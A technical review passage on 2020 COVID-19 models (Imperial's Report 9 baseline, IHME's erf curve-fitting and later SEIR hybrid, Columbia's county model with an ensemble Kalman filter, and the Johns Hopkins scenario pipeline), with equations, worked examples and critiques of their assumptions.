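Ferguson thinks the report overestimated the effect of closing schools because it assumed that children catch the virus as easily as adults. He also accepts that the group had too little time to vary its assumptions about distancing and quarantine. Some people attribute Uppsala University researchers' projections for Sweden to "the Imperial model", but Ferguson says the researchers wrote their own simulation and used neither the code nor the settings of CovidSim.

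A more basic objection is that no population would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands of people died. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called the scenario without measures or changes in behaviour unlikely in March 2020. They included it as a baseline for measuring the benefit of policies, and Ferguson adds that it was optimistic in one respect, since it assumed that patients could still get hospital treatment. The problem is that others treat this baseline as realistic. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) subtracts recorded deaths from the half million projected in Report 9 to get about 300,000 lives potentially saved, and argues that even then the measures cost far more per year of life saved than the NHS normally pays for a new drug. If people would have kept apart without being told to, government measures saved fewer lives but also did less harm, because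 some of the economic damage would have happened anyway.

In March 2020, researchers already disagreed about how much people would change their behaviour on their own. Steven Riley, Ferguson's colleague at Imperial, argued in a paper for SAGE that frightened people would slow the epidemic by themselves and stretch it out over as much as 18 months, and that the government should therefore choose suppression. Ferguson doubted that fear would prolong an epidemic so much, and has since cited Bulgaria as evidence. After lifting most of its restrictions, Bulgaria had excess deaths equal to 0.25% of its population in November and December 2020, and another 0.2% in the spring of 2021. Report 9 had projected that just under 0.8% of the British population would die in a single wave.

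## The IHME model: from fitting death curves to a hybrid with SEIR

On 26 March 2020, ten days after Report 9 appeared, IHME published a forecast of hospital demand for every American state. IHME is part of the University of Washington and had built the model for the university's hospital system, UW Medicine. According to IHME's press release, *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), other hospital systems and state governments had also asked for help. IHME estimated how many beds, ICU beds and ventilators each state would need each day for the next four months. It projected that national demand would peak in the second week of April, 41 states would run short of ICU beds, and about 81,000 people would die by July.

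Imperial College and Moghadas et al. had described outcomes under various policies, whereas IHME published a forecast, which assumed that every state would close down within a week and stay closed. Health officials badly wanted numbers for specific dates, and hardly anyone else was offering them.

### Why IHME started from deaths

IHME's team distrusted counts of confirmed cases because American laboratories were testing mainly people who were already seriously ill, while South Korea and Germany tested widely. Death counts depended less on testing. The team also expected deaths to track hospital demand closely, because severe illness follows a fairly predictable course by age.

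The team also had doubts about SEIR models. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), which they posted in April, argues that such models assume random mixing and therefore predict that 25% to 90% of the population will catch the virus unless governments act. In Wuhan, the outbreak had ended with confirmed infections in less than 0.5% of the population. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* repeats IHME's argument and adds that most SEIR models could not account for the responses of people and governments. That goes too far, since the Imperial group had modelled such responses in Report 9. But the Imperial group had to guess how much a closure would reduce contact, whereas the death curve from Wuhan already included the effect of a lockdown.

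Deaths lag hospital admissions, which makes them difficult to use for hospital planning. In the March version of the model, IHME assumed that patients who died did so ten days after admission if they were under 75 and eight days after if they were older. It therefore had to estimate current admissions from the deaths it forecast for more than a week later, so even its figure for beds currently in use was a forecast.

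IHME also had very few deaths to work with. Only 27 states had passed 0.31 deaths per million people, the threshold from which IHME counted days in each state. For the others, the team used confirmed cases to estimate when they would reach it, so the model still used the distrusted case counts for nearly half the states.

### A curve that falls as fast as it rises

IHME fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths with its own program, CurveFit. *Appendix B* (2020), the technical supplement to the April paper, gives the formula:

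$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\Bigl(1 + \operatorname{erf}\bigl(\alpha(t-\beta)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$D(t)$ is the cumulative deaths per head of population up to day $t$, with days counted from when a place passes the threshold. The error function, $\operatorname{erf}(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^x e^{-\tau^2}\,d\tau$, rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when $x$ is 0. $D(t)$ therefore rises from 0 to $p$, the final death rate. The growth parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises, and $\beta$ is the day on which daily deaths peak. Other modellers, and later IHME itself, use $\beta$ for the contact rate, which is a different quantity.

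Daily deaths are the slope of the curve:

$$D'(t) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\; e^{-\alpha^2 (t-\beta)^2}$$

This is the bell curve of the normal distribution. It depends on the date only through the square of $t-\beta$, so daily deaths must be the same ten days after the peak as ten days before it. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 10,000 people die in all, 564 die on the peak day, 208 on the tenth day before or after it, and 10 on the twentieth. Half of all deaths come before the peak, so the final total is twice the cumulative total at the peak. The biology of the virus does not require this symmetry. A lockdown can stop growth abruptly and still leave $R$ only slightly below 1, in which case deaths decline much more slowly than they rose.

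As with any S-curve, deaths before the peak are a very poor guide to the total. Suppose a state has 50 deaths today and the daily number is doubling every three and a half days. Those figures fit a curve with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 that peaks in 10 days and gives a total of about 2,400 deaths. They also fit a curve with an $\alpha$ of 0.07 that peaks in 20 days and gives about 9,000. The two curves imply nearly the same number of deaths so far, about 190 and 210, so a few weeks of noisy data aren't enough to tell which is right.

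### How closure dates moved the peak

IHME therefore needed some other evidence about when a state would peak, and it used the dates of closures. For each place $l$ it calculated a closure score $C_l$ and set

$$\beta_l = \gamma_l\, C_l$$

The score starts with the number of days a place spent above the death threshold before closing down. In March, IHME considered school closures, non-essential business closures, stay-at-home orders and severe travel restrictions. In its main weighting, a day with one of these measures in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two counted as 0.334, and a day with three or four counted as zero. A state that spent three days with no measures, six with one and three with two would score about eight days. IHME then added the delay between closure and peak observed in Wuhan, and scaled the result so that Wuhan's score was 1. The multiplier $\gamma_l$ is the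 number of days from threshold to peak in a place that closed as promptly as Wuhan did. Each extra day without closures delays the peak by roughly a day. In some versions of the March model, closures changed the final death rate $p$ rather than the timing of the peak.

Wuhan was the only place with a completed epidemic, so it largely determined the multiplier. The city had imposed all four measures within six days of passing the threshold, and its daily deaths peaked 27 days after the closures. IHME assumed that an American state with three of the four would follow a similar path, and admitted that its scoring of partial closures was arbitrary. The Johns Hopkins University review *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* considers a similar path unlikely, because China had also taken other steps, such as requiring masks in public.

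By mid-April, daily deaths had peaked in more places, and IHME estimated the multiplier from 13 of them: Wuhan, six Italian regions, four Spanish ones, and King and Snohomish counties in Washington state. IHME chose these places partly by judgement. According to *Appendix B*, an automatic test flagged 31 of 107 locations as past their peak in the data of 10 April, and IHME's experts cut the list to 19, though the April paper uses 13.

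From 17 April, IHME also replaced the invented weights with weights based on mobile phone data, which showed how much less people moved about after each kind of order. The weights differed considerably between the three data sources. Closing schools accounted for 37% of the score with Google's data and 20% with data from SafeGraph, a location data company. IHME ran the model with each set of weights and combined the results. This was better than guessing, but the weights measure how much an order changed movement, which is only loosely related to how much it changed infection.

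### From deaths to beds

In the second stage, IHME used a microsimulation, a program that generates patients one by one. For each forecast death, it created a patient who had entered hospital some days earlier. It then added patients who survive, using the ratio of admissions to deaths at each age, and assigned 24% of all the patients to intensive care, because 122 of 509 hospital patients in early American data had needed it. IHME then counted the simulated patients in hospital each day to estimate occupancy.

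IHME revised nearly every part of this calculation between its March and April papers. In the table, excess demand is the number of beds needed beyond those normally free, with the 95% range in brackets.

| | March paper | April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Locations past their peak | 1 | 13 |
| Assumed delay until all closures are in place | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Stay without intensive care | 12 days | 8 days |
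| Stay with intensive care | 8 days | 20 days, 13 of them in the ICU |
| ICU patients on ventilators | 54% | 85% |
| US deaths in the first wave | 81,114 (38,242–162,106) | 60,308 (34,063–140,381) |
| Excess demand for beds at the US peak | 64,175 (7,977–251,059) | 9,079 (253–61,937) |
| Excess demand for ICU beds at the US peak | 17,380 (2,432–57,955) | 9,356 (3,526–29,714) |
| Ventilators in use at the US peak | 19,481 (9,767–39,674) | 16,545 (8,083–41,991) |

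If hospitals admit 100 patients a day, 24 of whom need intensive care, and as many patients leave each day as arrive, the March lengths of stay imply a need for 76 × 12 + 24 × 8 = 1,104 beds, including 24 × 8 = 192 in intensive care. The new April lengths of stay imply a need for 76 × 8 + 24 × 20 = 1,088 beds, including 24 × 13 = 312 in intensive care. The total barely changes, but the need for ICU beds rises by 63%. If ventilated patients need a ventilator for their whole ICU stay, the number of ventilators needed rises from 104 to 265.

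Taken alone, the new lengths of stay would have sharply raised demand for ICU beds and ventilators, so they can't explain why the forecasts fell. Assuming a longer delay before closures should also have raised the forecasts, if anything. The ventilator figures in the table imply roughly 19,000 admissions a day at the peak in the March forecast and about 6,000 in the April forecast. Forecast deaths fell by only a quarter, so most of the difference must come from the number of admissions per death. In March, IHME had averaged this ratio over Italy, China and the United States. In April, it used each state's own ratio where it had one, and an American average elsewhere.

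Excess demand magnifies such changes because it counts only the patients beyond the number of free beds. If a state has 10,000 free beds and its forecast falls from 14,000 patients to 11,000, demand drops by about a fifth but excess demand drops by three quarters. This is one reason the forecast national shortage of beds could shrink by 86% in a month. The remaining shortage was all in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut.

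The ranges in the April paper leave out much of the uncertainty a planner would expect them to include. For the European countries in the study, where the peak had already passed, IHME put peak demand at 120,080 beds, with a range from 119,183 to 121,107. A range of about 1% either way is possible only if the team treated the lengths of stay and the admission ratios as exactly known, although it had changed most of them a month earlier. The paper also shows signs of haste. Its conclusion gives 1,584,737 deaths for the United States and Europe together, but its results add up to 203,396.

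### UW Medicine, the states and the White House

The April paper describes how UW Medicine used the forecasts. Managers saw that they had to create capacity quickly, so they suspended non-urgent operations, converted ordinary beds for COVID-19 patients and planned for a possible move to crisis standards of care, under which hospitals ration treatment to help as many people as possible. The plans would have temporarily raised bed capacity by 65%, but could do little about the shortage of ICU nurses. The wave was smaller than expected, and by April IHME's own figures showed no shortage of beds anywhere in Washington state. The lost operations cost the hospitals a good deal of income, but the preparations were reasonable in March, when the hospitals couldn't have known the wave would be smaller.

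*Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* describes how officials in Hawaii considered turning hotel rooms or a convention centre into hospital space with the help of the US Army Corps of Engineers. They had few or no epidemiologists to advise them, and IHME's forecast was free on the web. But Hawaii had fewer than five deaths at the time, and according to the same paper, IHME gave such states an admission ratio averaged from the seven American locations with the most cases. Even in IHME's April paper, the forecast of Hawaii's peak demand is 116 beds with a range from 20 to 434, which is too wide to settle whether to convert a convention centre.

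White House officials cited IHME's projections at briefings in March and April. On 31 March, IHME posted a television interview with Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus response coordinator, under the title "The Chris Murray Model", after its director, Christopher Murray. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* cites reports that the model influenced the administration's discussions of strategy. It is hard to tell which decisions the model changed, but a forecast of 60,000 deaths and a quick end to the epidemic was much more welcome than Imperial's projection of over a million deaths under mitigation.

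### Objections, and IHME's first revisions

On 14 April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) argued in *Caution Warranted* against relying on the model. They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run out of beds and that states should keep their restrictions. They mainly objected that IHME had extrapolated a curve with "no epidemiologic basis". They compared the method to Farr's law, an old rule that epidemics rise and fall along a normal curve. Several such curves can fit the same early data, as in the example above, and none allows for a second wave when restrictions end.

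IHME had noticed that many epidemics did not follow a bell curve. In some places, such as Liguria and New York, deaths stayed near their peak for a long time. For places with at least 18 days of data, the April version therefore used a weighted sum of 13 copies of the fitted curve, with peaks spaced two days apart from 12 days before the estimated peak to 12 days after it, and each weight between 0 and 1. The sum could have a flat top or a lopsided shape. But the last curve peaked only 12 days late and then fell as steeply as the others, so the model still could not produce a slow decline over two months. IHME acknowledged that the model could not capture second waves, and limited its forecasts to the first wave under continued restrictions.

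Jewell and colleagues also thought the model relied on unsuitable examples. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had isolated cases early through widespread testing. Places that bring deaths down first may be poor guides to places where similar control is harder. IHME responded by expanding from one location where deaths had peaked to 13, which reduced the influence of Wuhan. This didn't remove the bias, because places whose deaths hadn't peaked by mid-April still couldn't be included.

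The death counts were also unreliable. In Bergamo, excess deaths were several times the official COVID-19 figure. If officials miss a constant share of deaths, the curve keeps its shape, but Jewell and colleagues point out that reporting delays make early growth look slower than it is, and the model forecasts from early growth. IHME acknowledged that some places undercounted deaths and began to supplement the counts with hospital data. It calculated expected deaths for the next eight days from recent hospital patient numbers and the ratio of deaths to patients eight days earlier, and gave these estimates a fifth of the weight of reported deaths. Jewell and colleagues also criticized this approach, because hospitals reported their numbers poorly and inconsistently.

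Researchers at Johns Hopkins noticed that the uncertainty in the March forecasts narrowed further into the future, when it should have widened. This is probably because every version of the bell-shaped curve falls to zero by the summer, so the pessimistic and optimistic forecasts converge.

On 5 April, IHME adopted a better way to estimate the uncertainty in its forecasts. It withheld part of each location's data, forecast the withheld part, and measured the errors. For places with 20 days of data, the 95% range for daily deaths two weeks ahead ran from about a third of the central forecast to about triple that forecast. But IHME assumed that errors stop growing beyond the longest period it could test. It also used only the spread of the errors, not their average, so the range did not move up if the forecasts were consistently too low.

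The forecasts were also unstable. For New York, expected deaths rose from 10,243 on 27 March to 15,546 three days later. IHME had warned that even one or two more days of data would change its estimates, and the second figure lies well inside the first forecast's range of 5,167 to 26,444. But most readers looked at the central line. Jewell and colleagues suggested showing only the range in the graphs. They also warned against treating the top of the range as a worst case, because the model implied that less than 5% of people would catch the virus, and a higher share would mean more deaths than the upper limit. They thought the model might be reliable only in the short term. Researchers later tested this with its ICU forecasts for New York.

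The American death toll passed IHME's April forecast of about 60,000 before the end of that month, three months earlier than predicted, and exceeded 125,000 by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. Shortly before 4 May, IHME was forecasting 72,433 deaths by 4 August, although more than 68,000 people had already died, according to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*. That forecast allowed for only about 4,400 more deaths over three months, when well over a thousand Americans were dying on a typical day.

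### The hybrid of May 2020

On 4 May, IHME switched to a new model for its American forecasts. This nearly doubled the expected number of deaths, to 134,475 by early August, with a range from 95,092 to 242,890. IHME (2020) describes the new model as a hybrid of the March model and a model of disease transmission. The team first estimated the course of deaths, much as before, and then fitted an SEIR model to the result. The SEIR part could forecast a resurgence if people began to mix again.

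Murray attributed the higher figure mainly to people's behavior. KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions* quotes him blaming the "premature relaxation of social distancing" in many states. He also said that phone data showed more Americans going out, and on Fox News he added that movement over the previous six weeks had been strongly related to transmission. IHME had used phone data since April, but only to weight each type of closure, whereas the new forecast included movement itself.

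His explanation is incomplete. In its notes on the update, reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), IHME attributes the increase to changes in the death model as well as to mobility and distancing. The previous forecast had deaths disappearing almost at once, so it would have failed even if people had not left home more often.

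In the first hybrid, transmission depended on mobility, population density, testing and temperature. On 10 May, IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020) reported that transmission fell by 2% to 3% for each additional degree Celsius. At that rate, ten degrees of spring warming would cut transmission by about a fifth to a quarter, although Murray had described the effect of temperature as minimal a week earlier. The same update found that movement had begun to rise in several places well before their governments lifted any orders, so closure dates had become a poor guide to behaviour. IHME still assumed that the orders then in force would remain until infections were very low.

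IHME used this hybrid for about three weeks. After 26 May, it replaced the fitted bell curves with splines (flexible curves made of short pieces joined together) and kept the SEIR part, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. IHME had therefore dropped the bell curves by the time the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed IHME's assumptions beside those of other groups in June.

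### How the later model projects transmission

Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, published IHME's SEIR model in *Nature Medicine* in October. It divides infectious people into those who don't yet have symptoms, $I_1$, and those in the later stage, $I_2$. With $Z$ for the removed and $m$ for the mixing exponent, the equations are:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta(t)\,\frac{S\,(I_1+I_2)^{m}}{N}$$

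$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta(t)\,\frac{S\,(I_1+I_2)^{m}}{N} - \sigma E$$

$$\frac{dI_1}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma_1 I_1$$

$$\frac{dI_2}{dt} = \gamma_1 I_1 - \gamma_2 I_2$$

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \gamma_2 I_2$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is again the contact rate, which changes from day to day. The exponent $m$ allows for people mixing unevenly. Since $\gamma_1$ is 1/2, the stage before symptoms lasts two days on average.

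Most modellers choose a contact rate and calculate infections from it. Reiner and colleagues go the other way for the past. They combine deaths, cases and hospital data into a smooth series of daily deaths, then use the share of infected people who die at each age, and the delay between infection and death, to estimate how many people caught the virus each day. With daily infections known, the equations give the number of people in each state, and the only unknown left is $\beta(t)$:

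$$\beta(t) = \frac{\text{new infections on day } t \times N}{S\,(I_1+I_2)^{m}}$$

Suppose a state of 10 million people has 9.8 million still susceptible, 20,000 infectious and 5,000 new infections a day. With $m$ equal to 1, the contact rate is 0.255 a day. If people are infectious for four days, $R$ is 0.255 × 4 × 0.98, or almost 1, so infections hold steady. If greater movement raises the contact rate by 20%, $R$ becomes 1.2 and the epidemic grows again.

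To forecast, the team statistically relates past values of $\beta(t)$ to covariates, measurable quantities that might explain them. Those that change over time are mobility, testing per head, mask use and the usual seasonal pattern of pneumonia deaths, which had replaced temperature. Others, such as population density, smoking and air pollution, stay fixed for each state. The team projects the covariates forward, calculates the contact rate they imply, and shifts the result to match the average of the last two to four weeks. In this model, government orders affect transmission only by changing mobility, which in turn changes the contact rate.

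The model then calculated deaths from infections and, much as in March, used a microsimulation to convert both into bed demand. The bed forecasts therefore still depended on lengths of stay and admission ratios. The model also treated each state separately, with no travel between states and no differences in mixing between age groups.

The model's main figures are scenario projections, because they depend on what governments do. Reiner and colleagues projected 1,053,206 American deaths by the end of February 2021 if states kept lifting restrictions whatever happened. They projected 511,373 if each state closed down again for six weeks once daily deaths passed 8 per million people, and 381,798 if 95% of people also wore masks in public. The assumption about whether states would close down again accounts for the difference of more than half a million deaths between the first two scenarios.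 They considered the second scenario the most plausible. They set its threshold at the 90th percentile of the death rates at which states had first imposed their orders, assuming that governments would be more reluctant the second time.

The seasonal pattern mattered about as much. The second scenario projects about 312,000 deaths between late September and the end of February, or about 102,000 without the pneumonia covariate. When the team tested its covariates on data the model had not seen, pneumonia was the most useful in some periods and the least useful in others. In September, nobody had yet observed a full year of COVID-19, so there was no good way to decide between the two figures.

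Reiner and colleagues respond only briefly to critics of the first model, writing that simple statistical models were enough to capture the general pattern in the first months, but that later changes in the epidemic "overwhelmed" the model's purpose and some of its main assumptions. The model's forecast of total deaths failed within weeks, while most states still had their restrictions in place, so this account is rather generous. They have better evidence for the model that replaced it. In IHME's own comparison of models released in June, the median error of its death forecasts ten weeks ahead was 20.2%, against an average of 32.6% across all groups. That comparison covers only deaths, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts of hospital beds also improved.

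## County-level models of the United States: Columbia and Johns Hopkins

Two groups modelled the American epidemic county by county in the spring of 2020, one led by Jeffrey Shaman at Columbia University and the other by Justin Lessler at Johns Hopkins University. IHME forecast beds for whole states, but a state can have plenty of free beds while the hospitals in one city are full. Both groups used metapopulation SEIR models with counties as the local populations. They differed mainly in where the contact rates came from. The Columbia group estimated a rate for every county from reported cases and deaths, while the Johns Hopkins group at first let users set the rates so that officials could compare policies.

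### Columbia's counties by day and by night

The Columbia model was first built for China. In *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2020) fitted it to cases in 375 cities in the two weeks before Wuhan was locked down, and estimated that 86% of infections had gone unreported. Pei and Shaman adapted it to American counties in March, in *Initial Simulation of SARS-CoV2 Spread and Intervention Effects in the Continental US*. By early May, Shaman, Pei and Teresa Yamana were running it for all 3,142 counties. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Projections Suggest Potential Late May COVID-19 Rebound* lists the White House task force, the CDC, New York City and several states among the model's users.

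The model sorts people by the county where they live and the county where they work, which makes 60,232 groups. People mix with everyone in the county where they work for eight hours a day, and with everyone in the county where they live for the other sixteen. A resident of Westchester County with a job in Manhattan can catch the virus in Manhattan and later infect people in Westchester. The model takes its commuting figures from the Census Bureau and adds random trips in proportion to them. After 15 March, when many people had stopped commuting, it scales travel down using SafeGraph's phone data. If 30% fewer outsiders visited a county's shops and restaurants, 30% fewer people travel there in the model.

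The model also separates infectious people whose infections appear in the case counts, $I_r$, from those whose infections don't, $I_u$. For a single county without travel, the equations are:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S\,(I_r+\mu I_u)}{N}$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S\,(I_r+\mu I_u)}{N} - \sigma E$$

$$\frac{dI_r}{dt} = \alpha\sigma E - \gamma I_r$$

$$\frac{dI_u}{dt} = (1-\alpha)\sigma E - \gamma I_u$$

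Here $\alpha$ is the reporting rate, the share of infections that enter the case counts, and has nothing to do with IHME's growth parameter. The factor $\mu$ is the contagiousness of an unreported infection relative to a reported one. People with reported infections do not travel. The reproduction number, in the form given in *Compound Risks of Hurricane Evacuation Amid the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, is

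$$R = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\bigl[\alpha + \mu(1-\alpha)\bigr]\,\frac{S}{N}$$

From cases up to 13 March, Pei and Shaman estimated a contact rate of 0.95 a day, an infectious period of 3.56 days, a reporting rate of 8% and a $\mu$ of 0.64. The formula then gives an $R$ of 0.95 × 3.56 × (0.08 + 0.64 × 0.92), or about 2.3. Unreported infections account for 88% of the bracketed sum, and so of transmission, which means that isolating only people who tested positive would have achieved very little. To bring $R$ below 1, Americans would have had to cut their contacts by about 56%.

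In Pei and Shaman's model, reducing contact within counties by 25% or 50% flattened the national curve more than removing 95% of travel between counties. By mid-March the virus had already reached many places, where it could keep spreading without new arrivals.

### How the Kalman filter estimates the unknowns

The group estimated six parameters: the contact rate, the reporting rate, $\mu$, the lengths of the exposed and infectious periods, and a factor for random travel. It used an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, a kind of Bayesian fitting in which many copies of the model run side by side. The filter works roughly as follows:

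1. Give each copy different parameter values from the prior ranges, for instance a contact rate between 0.3 and 1.5 a day.
2. Run every copy forward by one day and note how many reported cases it predicts.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual count and move them towards it.
4. Adjust the quantities nobody can observe, such as the contact rate, according to how closely they vary with predicted cases across the copies.
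5. Repeat with the next day's data.

The size of the move in step 3 depends on how far the filter trusts each side. If the copies' predictions have a standard deviation of $s$ and the reported count has an assumed error of $e$, then

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{reported}-\text{prediction})$$

Suppose the copies predict 100 cases on average, the county reports 140, and $s$ and $e$ are both 20. The estimate moves halfway, to 120, and the spread between copies shrinks from 20 to about 14. If copies that predict ten more cases tend to have a contact rate 0.05 higher, this 20-case increase raises the estimated contact rate by 0.10.

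For the period up to 13 March, the group ran the filter over the data several times, starting each run from the previous run's estimates. After that, each county had its own contact rate and reporting rate, 6,284 parameters in all, while the other parameters started from the national estimates. Denser counties began with higher contact rates. Infections appeared in the case counts about nine days after a person became infectious, so the group adjusted each day's estimates using the cases and deaths from six days later.

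Reported cases can jump because the virus is spreading faster or because more people are being tested, and the filter has to estimate how much each contributed. Death counts help, but many counties had few or no deaths. Li, Pei and colleagues had tested the filter on simulated outbreaks with known parameters, and it recovered all six. But each parameter in those tests had a single value for all of China, which is much easier to estimate than two rates for every American county. *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for coupled biological populations* reanalyzes the Chinese data with newer algorithms that can find and correct several limitations in the original model and its estimates.

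### What the contact assumptions did to β

The filter estimates contact rates only up to the latest data, so the Columbia group had to assume how people would behave after that. In its March and April projections, it assumed that contact rates fell by 20% a week in every county with at least 10 reported cases in a week, starting 14 days before the projection date and continuing until the county's weekly cases began to decline. Two other versions used weekly cuts of 30% and 40%.

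By 2 May, 25 states had reopened or planned to do so shortly. The group assumed that the contact rate would rise by 10% in the week of reopening, either just once or again every week after that. It applied the rise to all counties in a reopening state and kept the rule of 20% cuts for the other states. A comparison scenario used that rule in all states.

The table shows the contact rate as a multiple of its starting value, if each change continues for four weeks and weekly changes compound.

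| Assumption | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cut each week | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 30% cut each week | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 40% cut each week | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Single 10% rise | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10% rise each week | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.46 |

In a county where $R$ starts at 2.27, weekly cuts of 20% bring it below 1 in the fourth week, cuts of 30% in the third and cuts of 40% in the second. Reported cases reflect infections from nearly two weeks earlier, so they keep rising after $R$ has fallen below 1, and the rule applies another cut or two. With 20% cuts, $R$ ends up at about 0.6 or 0.7. The rule was optimistic because it gave every badly hit county a fairly quick end to its epidemic.

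In its projections for reopening, the group estimated that $R$ was near or above 1 in many counties of the reopening states, so even a small rise in contact could restart growth there. In the comparison scenario, counties with growing case numbers kept reducing their contacts by a fifth every week instead of continuing as they had in April. The gap between the scenarios therefore combines the effect of reopening with that of extra distancing that might never have happened.

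The group projected a median of 43,353 reported cases and 1,841 deaths a day by 1 June with a single 10% rise, and 63,330 cases and 2,443 deaths a day with a further rise every week. It expected the rebound to become visible only two to four weeks after reopening. If $R$ starts at exactly 1, a single 10% rise makes infections double about every seven weeks, which is hard to notice in noisy local data. After four weekly rises, they double every 12 days.

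Shaman and his colleagues expected governments and individuals to react once infections climbed, but the model did not include any such reaction in reopening counties. They also warned that the data up to 2 May reflected infections from one to three weeks earlier, so the filter's estimates did not yet fully reflect the latest changes in behaviour. The model also increased contact only within the reopening states, not in neighbouring counties across the border.

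### From reported cases to hospital patients

The Columbia group forecast admissions using COVID-NET, a CDC surveillance network with hospitalization rates for 14 states. The group divided hospitalizations by confirmed cases to get the share of reported cases that end in hospital. It applied each of these states' shares to the state's counties, and the national average to counties in the other states. In data from New York City, people were admitted an average of six days after becoming infectious.

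In the model, people reach hospital about three days sooner than the average infection appears in the case counts. A hospital that waited for local case counts to rise would often have received patients before seeing that rise.

The share of reported cases that are hospitalized also falls as testing widens. Suppose a county reports 1,000 cases and 200 of them, or 20%, are hospitalized. If wider testing then finds 2,000 cases in an outbreak of the same size, 200 people will still need a bed, but a forecaster who applies the old share will expect 400. American testing was expanding that spring, so shares from past weeks would tend to make later forecasts too high.

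### Which counties would run out of critical care beds

*Flattening the curve before it flattens us* (Branas, Rundle and colleagues, 2020) combined the Columbia projections with a count of critical care beds in 3,108 counties. It covered the month from 24 March and used scenarios in which people reduced their contacts by 0%, 25% or 50%. At the parameter values of 13 March, even a 50% reduction would leave $R$ slightly above 1.

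They considered four levels of hospital response. At the very low level, hospitals use the 30% of ICU beds that are normally free and clear another 50% for COVID-19 patients. At the low level, they use 60% of a larger pool, which also includes operating rooms, recovery rooms and step-down beds (for patients between intensive care and the ward). At the medium level, they use 80% of that pool. At the high level, they also put a second patient on each ventilator in the ICU and step-down beds.

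The table gives the projected deaths among patients without a critical care bed, with the number of counties that run short in brackets.

| Hospital response | Critical care beds | Contact unchanged | Contact down 25% | Contact down 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 77,588 | 24,688 (64) | 11,972 (43) | 5,094 (27) |
| Low | 131,542 | 20,572 (52) | 8,882 (29) | 3,082 (16) |
| Medium | 174,891 | 17,742 (40) | 7,154 (24) | 2,044 (10) |
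| High | 278,850 | 13,268 (26) | 4,284 (15) | 1,065 (7) |

Halving contact, even with the weakest hospital response, prevents more of these deaths than the strongest hospital response does without a cut in contact. Extra beds help less because most of them are in counties that don't need them. Even when hospitals more than triple the supply of beds, 26 counties still run short, while most of the other 3,082 have beds to spare. With unchanged contact and the fewest beds, about nine tenths of the deaths are in the Northeast.

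Branas and colleagues assumed that 95% of patients who needed a critical care bed and did not get one would die. They based this on a report from Wuhan in which only about one in five critically ill patients survived, mostly because of intensive care. They thought perhaps one in twenty would survive without it.

That assumption is plausible for the sickest patients, but the paper calls all the resulting deaths "excess deaths", even though many of those patients would have died in intensive care too. In the worst case, about 26,000 people go without a bed and 24,688 of them die. If 80% would have died even with a bed, as in Wuhan, the shortage itself causes only about 3,900 deaths. If half would have died, as Report 9 assumed for patients needing critical care, it causes about 11,700. The ranking of the policies stays the same, but extra beds could save far fewer lives than the table suggests.

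Other simplifications have the opposite effect. Branas and colleagues counted beds but not nurses or doctors, although they knew that hospitals were already turning patients away for lack of staff. They also assumed that every bed had a ventilator. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health added that the study did not compare its projections with real data or base its contact reductions on evidence about particular measures.

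The group soon repeated the calculation for 2 April to 13 May. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Projects Areas Most Vulnerable to COVID-19 Patient Surge*, reducing contact could avert as many as 185,000 deaths in the Northeast and 33,000 in the Midwest. The earlier version's highest estimate for the whole country was 19,594. The new period ended only 19 days later, but a projection of unchecked growth has by far the most patients in those final days.

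### The Johns Hopkins scenario pipeline

*A scenario modeling pipeline for COVID-19 emergency planning* (Lemaitre, Grantz and colleagues, 2021) describes the Johns Hopkins model as four programs that run in sequence. The first places the initial infections, using either each county's first reported cases or air travel data. The second simulates transmission, the third calculates hospital demand and deaths, and the fourth writes a report with maps and graphs. Users set the assumptions in a single file and can replace one program without rewriting the others.

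Transmission follows an SEIR model with a mixing exponent, as in IHME's later version, and chance decides how many people move from one state to the next each day. Each person in county $i$ catches the virus at a daily rate

$$\lambda_i = \Bigl(1-\sum_{j\neq i}p\,\frac{M_{ij}}{N_i}\Bigr)\frac{\beta_i I_i^{\,m}}{N_i} + \sum_{j\neq i}p\,\frac{M_{ij}}{N_i}\,\frac{\beta_j I_j^{\,m}}{N_j}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the number of people who travel from county $i$ to county $j$ each day and $p$ is the share of the day they spend there. If a tenth of a county's residents work in the next county and spend half the day there, 5% of the weight falls on infections in the next county and 95% on those at home. Unlike Columbia's group, Lemaitre and colleagues could not yet vary travel over time, although they knew that people were travelling less.

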